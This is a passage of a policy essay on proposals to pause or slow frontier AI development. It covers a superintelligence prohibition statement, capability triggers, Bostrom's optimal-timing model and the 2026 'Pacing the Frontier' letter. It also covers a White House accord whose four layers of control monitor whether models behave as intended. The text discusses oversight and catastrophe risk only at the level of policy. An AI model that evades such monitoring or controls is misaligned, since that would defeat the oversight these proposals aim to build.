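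The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, argued for the prohibition in terms of the burden of proof. In a comment in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he says it would simply require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its own developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He doesn't consider this a ban in the usual sense.

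The size of the harm supports this argument. If the harm in the example were 2,000 units instead of 200, continuing by default would lead to a loss of 86.8 units even if the government acted on every alarm, because the monitoring misses a fifth of dangerous models. The loss from restricting at once would still be 20. The prohibition may also sacrifice fewer benefits than it seems to, since the signatories want developers to keep building AI tools for fields such as health and energy.

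In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for the prohibition, so an independent poll would be stronger evidence of public support.

The statement is incomplete as a conditional plan because it doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, how to measure public support, or who would declare that both conditions hold. Some experts might refuse to call superintelligence safe without evidence from systems close to it, but the prohibition could prevent anyone from building those systems. Developers approach superintelligence through a series of models, so somebody also has to decide which model is close enough for the prohibition to begin. They would need the same uncertain capability tests that a trigger does.

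### Stopping early or stopping at the trigger

Defenders of capability triggers argue that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause when the early company policies called for one. They say safety researchers would have lost the chance to study more capable models, and everyone else would have had less time to learn from using AI. The pause would also have prevented almost no risk of catastrophe, they argue, because the models of 2023 were too weak to cause one. In biology, the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, which used later models, are consistent with the 2023 models being too weak.

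A person could accept all of this and still want to halt AI development as soon as possible. Suppose the best time to halt is when models reach the level expected in early 2027, and governments need more than a year to agree on a worldwide halt. Negotiations that begin in late 2026 would then finish too late. The Thames planners made the same argument about lead time, and it is persuasive if the response is an international agreement that nobody has started to negotiate.

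An early pause might also make later ones easier by giving governments practice. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns in a 2026 working paper that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse the next one. Neither side has much evidence, because no government has tried a general pause on AI.

Critics also object that a trigger encourages developers to advance right up to the threshold and hope that they can stop there. A company loses nothing under the trigger by going at full speed until the trigger is met. If five developers reach the threshold at about the same time and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is 59 per cent. A safety buffer puts the threshold further from the danger, but developers still race to the threshold. Stopping by default removes this race only if every developer obeys the prohibition,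 which also requires enforcement.

### Bostrom on when to pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats both building superintelligence and delaying it as dangerous. He compares humanity to a patient with a serious heart condition, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but meanwhile people keep dying of old age and disease, which a safe superintelligence might be able to cure.

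In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. The model becomes more useful once waiting lowers the risk. The best time to wait is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 per cent.

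| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest wait is justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting takes years of people's lives for little extra safety, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom then argues that the pace of safety research will change once AGI exists. Researchers can do only so much before then, but afterwards they can test the actual system, watch how it fails and use it to speed up their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower gains as the easier problems run out. A pause of a given length therefore improves safety most if it comes just after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely. In many versions of the model, the best pause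 at that point lasts from a few months to a few years.

When Bostrom adds safety tests, the launch date in the best plan depends on the test results instead of being fixed in advance. The planner launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Each simulated test is weak, since a system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe passes four times out of five, but testing still improves the expected result. Bostrom notes that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

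His advice amounts to a different default at each stage. Development continues until AGI is possible, and release then waits for good enough evidence of safety. This keeps most of the learning that defenders of triggers care about, and the stop comes when testers have a real system to examine.

These results allow so much risk largely because Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who counts future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would also prevent every later life. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

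The simple model has a problem even for those who count only the living. It treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Few people would accept the second option, even though it would raise the average lifespan slightly, from 40 years to 42.

A late pause also requires someone to be able to stop at the last moment. Bostrom finds the idea of the leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions attractive, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months. A longer pause would need governments or several companies to act together, and they would have to prepare beforehand.

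### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading AI companies called for this kind of preparation in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They want the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures at publication (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

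The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. According to an early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of the staff at Google and Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was missing.

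The letter doesn't call for a slowdown now, and it doesn't specify a trigger for using the tools or who would decide when to use them. As Mowshowitz points out, this made it easier to sign, because people could support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it is time to act. If-then commitments have the same appeal, but they are at least meant to specify when to respond.

In economic terms, the signatories want governments to buy an option to slow AI down later. It would have several parts:

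- **Verification.** Every company has to know that its rivals are slowing down too. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.
- **A measure of pace.** METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard this is, even for evaluators with unusual access.
- **Legal permission.** Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, warns that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust issues, because competition law limits what rival companies can agree among themselves.
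- **Authority.** The companies want neutral guidance, backed by governments, that holds all of them to the same rules at the same time, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The American government already has a crude version of the last part. Earlier in the summer it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Nolan says these interventions had few rules and little transparency. They also targeted individual companies' products, whereas the signatories want to be able to slow research across the whole frontier.

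Other choices could make the option of slowing development less useful. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", 235 companies led by Microsoft signed a letter in favour of publishing model weights. It argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and that outside researchers can find flaws in open ones. OpenAI signed it later. Both letters may be right, but a government that slows development can't recall weights that are already public.

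### Could building the option replace using it?

Preparing to slow AI development can become a reason not to slow it. A government can point to its new tools whenever someone asks for a restriction, and companies can say they support slowing down while they keep racing each other.

Suppose that without the tools, a late restriction would prevent only half of the harm, and the government would act on only half of its alarms. Continuing by default would cost 36.4. If the tools raised these figures to 90 and 80 per cent, the cost would fall to 22.8, so a government that was going to continue anyway should pay up to 13.6 for them. But restricting at once costs 20, so a government that would otherwise have done so is worse off by 2.8, plus whatever it paid for the tools, if it builds them and continues instead.

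Ignoring what they cost to build, the tools are therefore worth building unless there was more than about an 83 per cent chance that the government would otherwise have restricted at once. No major government has seemed that close to a general halt, which weakens the objection. The objection is much stronger against tools that have only been promised. If the promise makes an immediate restriction less likely and nobody then builds the tools, the loss from continuing stays at 36.4 and the promise has only done harm.

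### After the letter

There have been more calls to slow down since July, but little sign of the tools. In a letter of 4 September that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Pachocki, quoted in Sloan (2026), *Pacing consensus*, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards across the industry.

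Later that month the United States and China agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents. This could help with the international part of the letter's request, although it doesn't provide a way to verify how fast anyone is developing AI. President Trump made clear that he didn't want to cooperate too much with China while America was ahead, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

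On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so this time xAI took part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
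2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said that about ten people would join a committee to oversee it. The text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but gives no condition for doing so. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

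Outside auditors at all six companies would help with a later slowdown, because somebody has to check what each company is doing. But the four layers concern how well a company controls its models, and none limits how fast it may develop the next one. Development therefore continues by default. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would never stifle the technology's growth.

People on the signatories' side disagreed about how much the accord had settled. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credits the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could become a substitute for action, which is what critics fear from an option that goes unused.

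Amodei's proposed waiting period between models would briefly change the default, because a company would have to hold a model back even if no one had proved it dangerous. Once the wait ended, unclear test results would again count in favour of continuing.
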